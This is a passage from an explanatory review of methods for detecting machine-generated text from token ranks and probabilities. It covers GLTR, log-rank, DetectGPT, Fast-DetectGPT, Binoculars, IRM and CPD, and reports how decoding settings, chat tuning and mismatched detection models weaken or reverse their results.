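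The researchers report recall (the true positive rate) and precision, the share of flagged texts that a machine wrote. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The rebuilt GLTR had a precision of 98.9%, a recall of 98.1% and an F1 of 98.5%. With BERT as the detection model, F1 was 79.6%. Genre therefore cannot be the main reason rank histograms work on truncated text. The longer texts and the low temperature may have helped.

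Pu and colleagues then changed the generator's decoding strategy without changing the classifier. They report the losses in recall as percentages of the original recall, and the following values are calculated from those percentages.

| Decoding strategy of the test texts | Recall with GPT-2 XL | Recall with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 98.1% | 80.6% |
| Top-k, k = 160 | 42.8% | 39.7% |
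| Temperature 0.9 | 8.9% | 34.4% |
| Top-p, p = 0.98 | 2.4% | 8.1% |

The 97.6% loss with top-p means that recall fell from 98.1% to 2.4%. The original precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%, which the change of decoding does not affect, so the classifier then flagged 2.4% of machine texts and about 1.1% of human ones. An automatic measure of the machine texts' quality, based on grammar, repetition and focus, rose by 2%. Four classifiers that used the wording itself instead of token ranks lost less, between 9.7% and 35.6% of their recall at the top-p setting that reduced it most.

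Retraining can recover some of the lost performance. After Pu and colleagues retrained the GPT-2 version on 1,000 new human texts and 1,000 new texts generated with k at 160, its recall at that setting rose from 42.8% to 99.2%. The histogram still contained the information needed to detect these texts, and only the weights and threshold were wrong. But a limit of 160 was the mildest of the three changes. Pu and colleagues do not report retraining results for top-p at 0.98, which lets the generator choose from nearly the whole tail of unlikely words. The near-chance scores that Ippolito and colleagues found at 0.96 suggest that retraining would recover less there.

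Retraining also requires knowing which sampling settings to prepare for. In experiments by Ippolito and colleagues, a BERT classifier trained on top-k text was right 90.1% of the time on top-k text but only 43.8% of the time on untruncated samples, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on untruncated samples was right 47.8% of the time on top-k text. Training on top-p text gave the most even results, 78% to 81% on all three strategies, probably because top-p at 0.96 lies between the other two in how much it truncates.

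How easy a sampling setting is to detect also depends on the score. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) includes a test of log-rank, which averages the logarithms of all the ranks in a text. On news-style text from the base model OPT-2.7B, log-rank had an AUROC of 0.95 at a temperature of 0.7, 0.82 with top-p at 0.96, and 0.72 with top-k at 40. For the newer Gemma-7B, the figures were 0.89, 0.68 and 0.59. Top-k text was the hardest to detect here, although it was the easiest for BERT. One likely reason is that top-k allows 39 alternatives even where the model gives one word nearly all the probability. Log-rank is sensitive to these alternatives, most of which top-p removes.

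### When the signal reverses

Loosening the decoding strategy can reverse the signal as well as weaken it. Dubois and colleagues took 2,000 human texts from eleven domains, along with their prompts, and had the base model Llama-3.2-3B write a counterpart to each under 37 settings. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3. The machine texts averaged 4.1 at a temperature of 0.7, 11.1 at 0.9 and 38.1 at 1.0. A test that treats low perplexity as a sign of a machine would therefore be right at 0.7 and wrong at 1.0, although 1.0 only means that the generator uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

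This is consistent with the finding that people use the tail about as often as models predict, because the models made those predictions from human-written context. A generator, however, continues from its own earlier output. After one strange word, its prediction of the next is less certain, so another strange word is more likely. Small errors can accumulate until the text is less predictable than human writing.

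The table shows how two zero-shot detectors, Binoculars and the related Fast-DetectGPT, performed on some of these texts. Both adjust for a model's uncertainty at each position, so they should be less sensitive to the settings than plain perplexity.

| Setting | Average perplexity | Binoculars (AUROC) | Fast-DetectGPT (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
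| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 16.0 | 0.954 | 0.866 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 547 | 0.016 | 0.477 |

Where the AUROC is near 0, the detector still separates human from machine text but ranks them in the wrong order. By contrast, Fast-DetectGPT fails to separate them at a repetition penalty of 1.05, where its AUROC is 0.444 and its scores for the two overlap almost entirely. RAID also found that repetition penalties make machine text harder to detect.

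Perplexity alone does not predict where a detector will fail. Average perplexity was higher with top-k at 50 than at 75 or 100, which suggests that a few extreme texts dominate some of the averages. Across the settings, the AUROC of Binoculars correlated at −0.46 with the perplexity of the generated texts, but at −0.91 with their average entropy. Dubois and colleagues trace these failures to disagreement between the two models that these detectors compare. The models disagree more on chaotic text, and the scoring formulas count disagreement as a sign of human writing.

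The temperature at which a score reverses depends on the other settings. Luo and colleagues kept a top-k limit of 50 in their tests and saw reversals only at temperatures above 1.2. A tester who does not know all the settings cannot tell whether to expect machine text to score above or below the human range.

The second threshold that Dubois and colleagues suggest would let the test flag texts with unusually high or unusually low scores, but the test would catch fewer of the machine texts that a single threshold is meant to detect. Suppose human and machine scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the tester accepts a false positive rate of 5%. If machine texts score three standard deviations above human ones on average, a single threshold catches 91% of them. Splitting the 5% between the two ends requires a stricter threshold at each, which lowers the figure to 85%. The test then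 also catches 85% of machine texts that lie equally far on the other side, where a single threshold would catch almost none. With a gap of only two standard deviations, the detection rate falls further, from 64% to 52%.

A two-sided test cannot help when machine scores fall in the middle of the human range. The perplexity of Llama's text rises with temperature and passes the human average at a temperature between 0.9 and 1.0. Near that point, a perplexity test fails whether it flags low or high scores, and people do use temperatures in this range. At temperatures well above 1, much of the output is nonsense that a reader would notice without a detector.

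A one-sided test wrongly flags human writers whose prose is unusually predictable. With the second threshold, it would also flag those whose prose is unusually hard to predict, which could include poets, people who mix languages and anyone who makes many spelling mistakes. It would probably flag *Finnegans Wake*, which GLTR's colours clearly mark as human.

### How chat tuning makes text predictable again

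GPT-2 and the Llama model in these tests are base models, trained only to continue text. The models behind chat assistants are trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This chat tuning concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so these models mostly choose high-ranked tokens even without a strict decoding rule.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect with the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens the model is choosing among. It equals 2 raised to the average entropy in bits. The five candidates in the dog example have an entropy of 1.83 bits, which corresponds to about 3.6 equally likely words. When "cat" has a probability of 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, the branching factor is about 1.2.

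Yang and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama models on news, stories, exam questions and other tasks, and found that tuning made the branching factor two to five times smaller. At the start of an answer, tuning could lower it from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to decline as the text went on, in both base and tuned models. Giving a base model a few opening words in the style of a chat assistant lowered its branching factor too. The researchers therefore suspect that tuning mainly steers the model towards predictable paths it had already learned.

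With so few plausible alternatives, the decoding strategy has little effect. If "cat" has a probability of 0.96, top-k and top-p remove almost none of the probability, and raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers the chance of "cat" only to 0.94. The same increase can make a base model incoherent, because at many positions its probability is spread over a long tail of words.

Some detection results fit this account. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) tested a detector based on variations in surprise on texts from eight versions of a model, generated at various temperatures and top-p values. Accuracy was 97.33% for the base version and 100% for versions tuned on human preferences or for extended reasoning. Garcés Arias and colleagues reported an AUROC above 0.98 for classifiers using only predictability and variety of wording on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku at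 their providers' default settings. These models are older, and the classifiers were trained on examples of their output, so the figures show that a difference exists but don't show that a threshold set without such training would detect it.

*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Five recent instruction-tuned models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, wrote news, stories, encyclopedia text and answers to questions, and a small Qwen model that did not see the instructions was used to score the results. The average AUROC was 0.767 for log-rank, 0.772 for average token probability and 0.812 for entropy. As expected, the machine text was more predictable, and all three scores beat Binoculars, which averaged 0.599. They were still far from reliable. The AUROC of log-rank ranged from 0.894 on answers to general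 questions down to 0.595 on answers to biomedical ones. In a separate test on one of the models, more random decoding again made detection harder for every method.

Part of the shortfall arises because the detector can't see the generator's instructions. If a user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper called Ilse, the generator gives the name a probability close to 1 at the point where it appears, but a detection model that sees only the story gives it a low one. Tuning makes the text predictable given the request, but not necessarily without it. Creative writing can weaken the signal further. On stories by GPT-5-chat, *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* reports an AUROC for log-rank of only 0.66 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.55 with top-p at 0.96.

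## Scores that correct for how predictable the passage is

A detection model that has only the finished story ranks a name the user asked for as unlikely, so machine text can look human. Human text can also look machine-made, because recipes, contracts and other formulaic texts consist largely of top-ranked words whoever writes them. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) note that a model that continues "1, 2, 3," with "4, 5, 6" produces text of very low perplexity. But when they asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the result had a higher perplexity than the average human text. They call this the capybara problem.

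Most detectors since 2023 therefore compare a text's predictability with an estimate of how predictable any text would be in the same place. They differ mainly in where they get the estimate.

### Log-rank and its ratio to log-likelihood

Average log-rank is the simplest successor to GLTR's histogram, and it does not yet make this comparison. It replaces the colour bands with a single formula, in which rᵢ is the rank of token i and n is the number of tokens:

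log-rank = (1/n) Σ ln rᵢ

Average log-rank takes the natural logarithm of each rank before averaging, so rank 1 counts as 0, rank 10 as 2.3, rank 100 as 4.6 and rank 1,000 as 6.9. This keeps one word at rank 20,000 from dominating the score, as it would in a plain average of ranks. If the five tokens of "The dog chased the ball" have ranks 1, 4, 3, 1 and 2, their logarithms add up to 3.18, for an average of 0.64. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text. Mitchell and colleagues tested both averages on news articles by five open models, and the model that generated each article also computed the ranks. The AUROC was 0.76 for average rank and 0.87 for average log-rank.

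Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, combined ranks with probabilities in the log-likelihood log-rank ratio, or LRR:

LRR = −Σ ln pᵢ / Σ ln rᵢ

The score is a ratio whose numerator measures the total surprise of the words by their probabilities and whose denominator measures it by their ranks. A high ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. For the dog sentence, the probabilities used earlier give a ratio of 8.99/3.18, or 2.83. Changing "ball" to "cat" raises the ratio to 3.34, and changing it to "moon" lowers the ratio to 2.71. A word of rank 1 adds to the numerator but not to the denominator, so a text full of top-ranked words gets a high ratio. If an unusual subject makes every word harder to predict, the numerator and denominator both grow, which cancels some of the effect on the ratio.

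This correction is crude because the formula ignores how open the choice was at each position. If "cat" had a probability of 0.96 and "ball" came second at 0.01, choosing "ball" would depart much more sharply from the prediction. Yet the sentence's ratio would rise to 3.84, a more machine-like score.

### Comparing a text with rewrites of itself

DetectGPT, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2023, estimates the expected predictability from slightly altered copies of the text. The program blanks out random pairs of words until 15% of the text is gone, and T5, a Google model, fills the gaps. It does this about 100 times. The detection model then computes the log probability of the original x and of every rewrite x̃:

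score = (ln p(x) − average of ln p(x̃)) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities. Suppose a generated news item has a log probability of −300 and its rewrites average −318, with a standard deviation of 9. Its score is 2.0. A human-written article at −340 whose rewrites average −343, with the same standard deviation, would score 0.33. A recipe written by a person might have a log probability of −250, making it more predictable than either, but its rewrites would also be recipes and similarly predictable. If they average −252, with a standard deviation of 8, the recipe scores only 0.25.

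The method relies on Mitchell and colleagues' hypothesis that generated text lies near a local peak of the probability function, where almost any small change makes the text less probable, while changes to human text can raise or lower its probability. They show that the average drop approximates the function's curvature around the text, which is how sharply the function bends there. The rewrites must be fluent, because random word swaps would lower the probability of any text.

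When the model that generated the text was also used to detect it, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 on news and 0.92 on Wikipedia passages, compared with 0.87 for log-rank on both. On stories, it improved on log-rank's 0.96 by only 0.01. DetectGPT doesn't use ranks, but Su and colleagues' second method, NPR, applies log-rank to the original passage and its rewrites. NPR needs fewer rewrites than DetectGPT for the same accuracy, but it is still much slower than LRR.

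### Comparing each word with its alternatives

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the need for rewrites. Their method leaves the text as it is and compares each word with the other words that a model predicts at that position:

score = (ln p(x) − μ) / σ

The formula resembles DetectGPT's, but μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the log probability when each word is drawn independently from the predictions, with the preceding text unchanged. Bao and colleagues first estimated them from 10,000 random draws and then found an exact calculation. If the same model makes the predictions and scores the text, the numerator is the text's log probability plus the total entropy of the predictions. GLTR already recorded both quantities at every position but displayed them separately.

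In the dog example, the entropy of the five candidates is 1.83 bits, which is the average surprise to expect. "Cat" has a surprise of 1 bit, 0.83 less than expected, and "ball" has 2 bits, 0.17 more. If a text has 100 positions like this one, and the writer chooses the likeliest word 70 times and the second likeliest 30 times, the total surprise is 130 bits. The model's predictions imply a total of 183 bits with a standard deviation of 10.3, so the score is 5.1. Choosing the likeliest word all 100 times would score 8.0. But if "cat" had a probability of 0.96 at each position, choosing it every time would score only 2.0, because almost anyone would have chosen that word.

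When a model scores text sampled from its own untruncated probabilities, the observed surprise matches the expected surprise on average, so the score is about 0. Bao and colleagues report scores of about 0 for human text and about 3 for machine text. Their generators must therefore have favoured likely words more than the scoring model's probabilities implied. The score measures that preference, which comes from decoding, tuning or a difference between models, so like the histogram, it depends on the generator's settings.

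Binoculars divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts, and it takes the expected surprise from a second model:

B = Σ −log p₁(xᵢ) / Σ Σ −p₂(v) log p₁(v)

The numerator is the text's log-perplexity under the first model, which is its average surprise per position. The denominator, called cross-perplexity, is the average surprise of the second model's predictions under the first model. Suppose the second model gives the five words probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and their average surprise under the first model is 2.05 bits. The text with 130 bits over 100 positions then scores 1.30/2.05, or 0.63. Low scores suggest machine-generated text, while human text averages about 1.

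The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-generated. Its log-perplexity was 2.20. If that figure is the numerator of the score, the denominator was about 3.0, so the models' predictions implied a continuation even more surprising than the actual text. DetectGPT misclassified the same paragraph as human-written.

Legal formulas are still hard to classify. Hans and colleagues tried eleven famous texts, and three scored on the machine side, including the US Constitution at 0.76, much of which language models have memorized. They point out that a model would be likely to produce such a text, so the score is consistent with what the method measures, but it still misidentifies the author. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, on the human side.

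The table sets out what each score retains of the rank idea and what it costs.

| Score | Basis of comparison | Use of ranks | Computation per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | None | Ranks without bands | One run of one model |
| LRR | Probabilities against ranks | Ranks in the denominator | One run of one model |
| DetectGPT | About 100 rewrites | None | 100 rewrites and about 101 runs |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Other words predicted at each position | None, but still compares a word with its alternatives | One run of one or two models |
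| Binoculars | A second model's predictions | None, as above | One run of each of two models |

For news articles by five models, Bao and colleagues measured about 22 hours with DetectGPT and 4 minutes with Fast-DetectGPT, which drops the rewrites. Binoculars is also quick, but its two models must split text into the same tokens.

These are the average AUROCs from the 2023 tests by Bao and colleagues. The first column covers news, Wikipedia passages and stories written by five open models, each of which scored its own text. In the other two columns, older open models scored news, stories and biomedical answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4.

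| Score | Five open models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| LRR | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The corrections helped in every case when the generator was available, but plain log-rank beat both LRR and DetectGPT when it was not. A correction adds its own noise, and estimating expected predictability with the wrong model can make detection worse than using no correction.

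Bao and colleagues report a gain of about 75% over DetectGPT, meaning that their method closes about three quarters of the gap between DetectGPT's score and a perfect one. For the five open models, the score rose from 0.955 to 0.989. In January 2024, Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught more than 90% of news articles, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Both results concern models that are now several generations old.

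### Giving more weight to unlikely words

All these scores treat every token alike, so stock phrases that people and machines share make the two harder to tell apart. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep only the least probable 15% of a text's tokens, or 30 tokens out of 200. In news text by Llama 3 8B, the average log-rank of human and machine tokens differed by 1.59 in this group and by only 0.45 among high-probability tokens. The method returns to GLTR's red and purple words, but its cut-off depends on the text instead of being a fixed rank.

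Their score, called Uncertainty, combines two quantities at these positions. The first is the average log probability of the words that appear. The second describes the shape of the whole distribution with Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable parameter α:

H = log(Σ pᵅ) / (1 − α)

For the dog example, the Rényi entropy is 2.05 bits at α = 0.5, which gives the tail more weight, and 1.55 bits at α = 2, where the head dominates. Ordinary entropy is 1.83 bits. Using the shape of the distribution is meant to make the score more stable, because replacing one word with a rarer synonym changes that word's probability far more than it changes the shape. A second version, Uncertainty++, first compares the average log probability with the value expected from random draws, as Fast-DetectGPT does.

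Most of the benefit comes from selecting the unlikely words. On Reddit posts, the AUROC of Uncertainty++ was 0.956. It fell to 0.889 when Guo and colleagues used all tokens, but only to 0.947 when they left out the entropy term. On text by GPT-Neo 2.7B, applying the same selection to older scores raised the AUROC of log-rank by 0.19 and that of Fast-DetectGPT by 0.04. The test texts and the detection model stayed the same, so these gains can only come from better use of the same signal.

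Keeping only the unlikely tokens does not help with every generator. On Reddit posts by GPT-4 Turbo, Uncertainty++ scored 0.953 with all tokens and 0.889 with only the unlikely ones. On scientific abstracts by GPT-5, it scored 0.941 with the selection, while Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.817, but on the same model's answers to financial questions it scored only 0.774. A user who does not know the generator cannot tell whether discarding 85% of the text will help.

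### Comparing a tuned model with its base

Chat tuning suggests another way to cancel the effect of the subject. A recipe is predictable to a base model and to its tuned version alike, whereas the typical wording of a chat assistant is more probable under the tuned one. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, therefore use the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

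score = Σ ln (p_tuned(xᵢ) / p_base(xᵢ))

IRM scores a passage by comparing the probability of each word under a language model before and after tuning. Each word contributes the natural log of its probability after tuning divided by its probability before. If tuning raises the probability of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.70, "cat" adds 0.34 to the score. If it lowers the probability of "ball" from 0.25 to 0.15, "ball" subtracts 0.51. A high total suggests that a machine wrote the passage. The method runs each of the two models once and doesn't use ranks.

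The name comes from the theory of tuning. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward, a number that stands for human approval, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The best possible tuned model gives each text the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that the reward equals a constant times the log ratio above, plus a term that is the same for every text. Anyone with both the base and tuned models can thus calculate an implicit reward without training a reward model. Liu and colleagues reason that this should work on unknown generators because developers train all strong models to earn high rewards.

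Their own results cast doubt on that explanation. Two reward models trained to predict human preferences had AUROCs of only 0.46 and 0.51 on text from four generators, while IRM reached 0.97, so a general measure of approval evidently does not separate people from machines. IRM more likely detects particular wording patterns that tuning produces in many models. Its performance also depends heavily on which pair of models it uses. With Gemma 2 2B instead of Llama 3.2 1B, its AUROC on the same texts was 0.87, and it fell slightly behind Binoculars across the whole benchmark, which also contains altered texts.

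### Changing the context

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, compare two predictions by the same model, one from the full preceding text and one from the last word alone. The difference in log probability is what the word gains from the earlier context. Their method, Context Perturbation Discrepancy or CPD, subtracts the gain to be expected at that position, adds up the differences and divides the total by its expected standard deviation:

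difference = log (p(x) / q(x)) − Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

Here p is the prediction from the full text, q is the prediction from the short context, and the sum runs over all candidates v. For example, if the model sees only "the", it might give "cat" a probability of 0.10, "ball" 0.25, "car" 0.40, "squirrel" 0.05 and "moon" 0.20. Restoring "The dog chased" raises "cat" from 0.10 to 0.50, a gain of 2.32 bits, but leaves "ball" at 0.25, a gain of 0. The expected gain is 0.90 bits, and subtracting it means that "cat" contributes +1.42 bits to the score and "ball" contributes −0.90. A high total suggests that a machine wrote the text.

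When the expected gain was not subtracted, the AUROC on the three test sets fell from 0.92–0.98 to 0.58–0.66. A high raw gain may only mean that the earlier text makes the next words predictable, as when a story repeats a character's name.

Tang and colleagues also separated the contributions of the two contexts. The full-context part is the numerator of the Fast-DetectGPT score, and the short-context part is new. The table gives the AUROC of each part and of their combination, with scores averaged over tokens.

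| Test set | Full context only | Short context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| DetectRL-X | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| HART | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

On GEN, nearly all the information came from the short context, because the machine texts contained fewer words that commonly follow the word before them. On HART, the older signal was stronger. CPD thus adds evidence that a rank or probability from the full text does not contain, and the combination is more dependable because the two parts fail on different texts.

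CPD also needs fairly little time and memory. On one graphics card, it took 0.18 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory per text. Simple scores such as log-likelihood took about 0.12 seconds and 14 gigabytes, and Fast-DetectGPT with two models took 0.23 seconds and 28 gigabytes.

### Learning the correction from labelled texts

Other refinements are no longer zero-shot, because they fit part of the score to examples. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) learns a witness function, which transforms values so that their averages differ as much as possible between two groups. It applies this function to the log probabilities before adding them up, whereas Fast-DetectGPT adds them up unchanged. The learned function might, for instance, treat all extremely unlikely words alike, so that one misspelling cannot decide the result.

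Zhou and colleagues prove guarantees for the method's true and false positive and negative rates. These guarantees hold only under their assumptions, and a learned function may not work on texts unlike its training examples. The paper reports improvements over the best earlier method in nearly every combination of dataset and generator, with the largest gain being 37%.

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, built an addition that can sit on top of any of these scores. It uses two regularities:

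- Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the method pulls each score towards those on either side. It gives little weight to roughly the first 20 tokens, where the model has little context and scores fluctuate.
- In machine text, scores vary less in the later part of the document. The method measures this variation in several ways and looks up how many training texts with a similar value were machine-written. If the share is 80%, that measure contributes 0.8 to an average, which the method then adds to the detector's score with a learned weight.

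Wu and colleagues fitted the method on answers by GPT-4 to general questions and tested it on answers by five models, including GPT-4. At a false positive rate of 1%, the addition raised the share of machine answers caught from 50.7% to 71.1% for log-rank, from 42.2% to 67.3% for Fast-DetectGPT, and from 45.1% to 68.7% for AdaDetectGPT.

A second test, on student essays, suggests where the improvement comes from. The researchers trained the detector on essays generated by the open model GPT4All and tested it on essays generated by ChatGPT, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

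| Score | Caught alone | Caught with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 68.6% | 95.5% |
| Log-rank | 79.1% | 93.3% |
| DetectGPT | 0.0% | 95.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.6% | 97.9% |
| AdaDetectGPT | 20.7% | 97.9% |

Scores that began far apart all ended between 93% and 98%, so the labelled examples and the measures of variation must account for most of the final performance. They did not work equally well on every generator. The five detectors with the addition caught only 31% to 40% of essays by Claude.

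### Better scores or different tests

The papers on Uncertainty++, IRM and CPD, published in 2025 and 2026, report large gains on unaltered text. The table lists the new scores' AUROCs beside those of the older scores on the same texts. The figures from Liu and colleagues come from the part of their benchmark that compares generators.

| New score | Test texts | Log-rank | Fast-DetectGPT | New score's AUROC |
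|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty++ | News, stories and Reddit posts by 12 models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| IRM | DetectRL: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| CPD | GEN: eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Llama families | Not tested | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| CPD | DetectRL-X: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max | Not tested | 0.69 | 0.92 |
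| CPD | HART: six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not tested | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Fast-DetectGPT ranges from 0.47 to 0.91 in this table, and it reached 0.96 on ChatGPT text in its own paper. CPD improves on it by 0.47 on GEN but by only 0.08 on HART, although CPD's own results on the two differ by just 0.04. The size of a gain therefore depends at least as much on how badly the older score does on the chosen texts as on how well the new one does.

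GEN is a difficult test set because it includes generators for which the old signal reverses. Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.03 on text by GPT-OSS-20B and 0.78 on text by the larger GPT-OSS-120B. CPD kept the right order for both, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.96. Its advantage on GEN is real, but it mainly shows that CPD avoids a reversal, not that it extracts twice as much information.

Results also vary with the detection model. Liu and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT with a single small Llama model, whereas Tang and colleagues used two larger Falcon models. When Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 models to score essays, log-rank caught 79% of the ChatGPT essays and Fast-DetectGPT caught under 2%, although Fast-DetectGPT had outperformed log-rank in its original tests. Wang and colleagues likewise found that log-rank did much better than Binoculars on text from recent models when a small Qwen model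 did the scoring. The choice of detection model also affects the new scores. CPD's AUROC on GEN dropped from 0.94 to 0.80 when Tang and colleagues replaced Falcon 7B with its instruction-tuned version.

Guo and colleagues also tested Lastde++, a 2025 detector that tracks how token probabilities vary along the text. Uncertainty++ beat log-rank by 0.18 on average, but it beat Lastde++ by less than 0.02. CPD beat its strongest competitor by 0.26 on GEN and 0.19 on DetectRL-X, margins that are harder to attribute to a weak baseline. Tang and colleagues did choose the length of the short context using separate texts from GEN, but they kept the same setting for the other two sets.

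The experiments that change one component at a time are better evidence of progress than the rankings of the methods. They show that concentrating on unlikely words strengthens the old signal for many generators, and that using a second context adds a new signal. They do not show which method is best, because Guo, Liu, Tang and their colleagues did not test one another's scores.

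## Performance on unknown and newer language models

A rank histogram works best when the model that generated the text also ranks its words. This is rarely possible, so in practice the method depends on a second model assigning high probability to the same words. Models differ in training data, vocabulary and tuning, and each difference can shift the histogram.

### How a mismatch shifts the histogram

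Suppose the generator picks each token v with probability r(v), while the detection model gives it probability p(v). The average surprise under the detection model is then

−Σ r(v) log₂ p(v) = H(r) + Σ r(v) log₂ (r(v) / p(v))

The first term on the right is the generator's entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. A generator with very low entropy can therefore still produce text to which another model assigns low probability.

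In the dog example, a chat-tuned generator might give "squirrel" a probability of 0.96 and the other four words 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.32 bits. If the detection model keeps the original probabilities, "squirrel" has a probability of 0.07 and rank 4, and the generator's words have an average surprise of 3.79 bits, compared with 1.83 bits for words drawn from the detection model's own predictions. The generator's text therefore scores as less predictable than text sampled from the detection model, even though the generator produces the same word 96% of the time.

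Tuning causes this kind of mismatch when it teaches the generator phrases to which the detection model assigns low probability. Differences in training data can cause it too. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it assigns a low probability to the word "COVID" in a news story, whereas a newer generator assigns it a much higher one. Differences in token vocabulary have a smaller effect. If the generator writes "squirrel" as one token and the detection model splits it into "squ" and "irrel", the first piece may be far down the ranking, but the second will almost certainly have rank 1. One unlikely word then adds a green token to the histogram. This happens in human texts as well, so it mainly changes where the threshold should be.

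A mismatch is most harmful when it makes machine text score as more human than human text. This happened to log-likelihood on GPT-OSS-20B but not on the larger GPT-OSS-120B, so knowing the generator's developer would not have revealed which way to read the score. Tang and colleagues found that five of their older detectors had AUROCs below 0.5 on the same five of eight generators, and above 0.5 on the other three. All five detectors relied on Falcon models, so the reversal probably depends on how each generator's text relates to Falcon's predictions.

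### Text from commercial services and a Reddit bot

Most tests use text that researchers generated themselves. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Pu and colleagues instead bought 1,000 articles from each of three commercial writing services and collected 887 comments by a GPT-3 bot that had interacted with Reddit users for a week before they noticed it was a bot. The researchers matched each set with an equal number of human texts of the same kind, then ran the GLTR classifiers they had already trained on GPT-2 XL output. The table gives the F1 scores in percent. The services supplied the descriptions of their generators, which the researchers could not verify.

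| Source | Generator | GLTR with GPT-2 XL | GLTR with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | GPT-2 XL | 98.5 | 79.6 |
| AI-Writer, news | Custom models | 1.6 | 64.8 |
| ArticleForge, news | Fine-tuned GPT-2, BERT and T5 | 44.1 | 85.6 |
| Kafkai, marketing and security articles | Fine-tuned OpenAI models, including GPT-2 | 1.0 | 41.4 |
| Reddit comments | GPT-3 | 61.5 | 83.4 |

On sets that are half human and half machine text, a program that flags every text as machine-generated has an F1 of 66.7%. The GPT-2 version scored lower than that on all four new sources, and the BERT version did on two. An F1 of 1.0% means the classifier detected at most about one in a hundred Kafkai articles.

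The result on Kafkai's text is surprising if the service used GPT-2, because the detection model was from the same family. Fine-tuning on millions of articles may have changed the generator's word probabilities, or the service may have used a looser decoding strategy. The same classifier had lost nearly all its recall when Pu and colleagues changed only the decoding strategy. The test shows that a fixed histogram classifier can fail on purchased text, but it does not isolate the effect of using the wrong detection model or clearly explain BERT's better results.

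Three classifiers trained on news articles, one of them released by other researchers, scored between 76.9% and 94.9% on the two news sets. A BERT classifier trained on general web text scored only 28.8% and 19.7% on the same sets, so training on wording did not by itself prevent poor performance. But further training on just ten human and ten machine comments from Reddit raised its F1 on that source from 14.1% to 71.5%, and training on 100 of each raised it to 95.2%. Pu and colleagues did not refit the histogram classifiers to the new sources, although refitting had worked when the top-k setting changed.

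### Eleven generators in RAID

The RAID dataset allows a broader comparison. Dugan and colleagues took 14,971 human texts of eight kinds, from news and scientific abstracts to poems and recipes, and had eleven generators write new texts for each title. Each generator wrote one text with greedy decoding and one with untruncated sampling. The open models also wrote two more, using the same two methods with a repetition penalty of 1.2. This gave about 509,000 machine texts, and eleven kinds of alteration, such as misspellings, raised the total above six million. The results below are for unaltered text.

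The appendix shows that the "GLTR" in this comparison is simpler than the original classifier. It uses GPT-2 small and a single cut-off at rank 10, so its score is apparently the share of a text's tokens that are green. It treats yellow and purple words alike. Dugan and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of text so that 5% of the human texts exceeded it. The thresholds ranged from 0.726 for abstracts to 0.863 for recipes. The invented text A, with 78% green tokens, would count as machine-written if it were a Reddit post (threshold 0.767) but as human if it were a news article (0.788).

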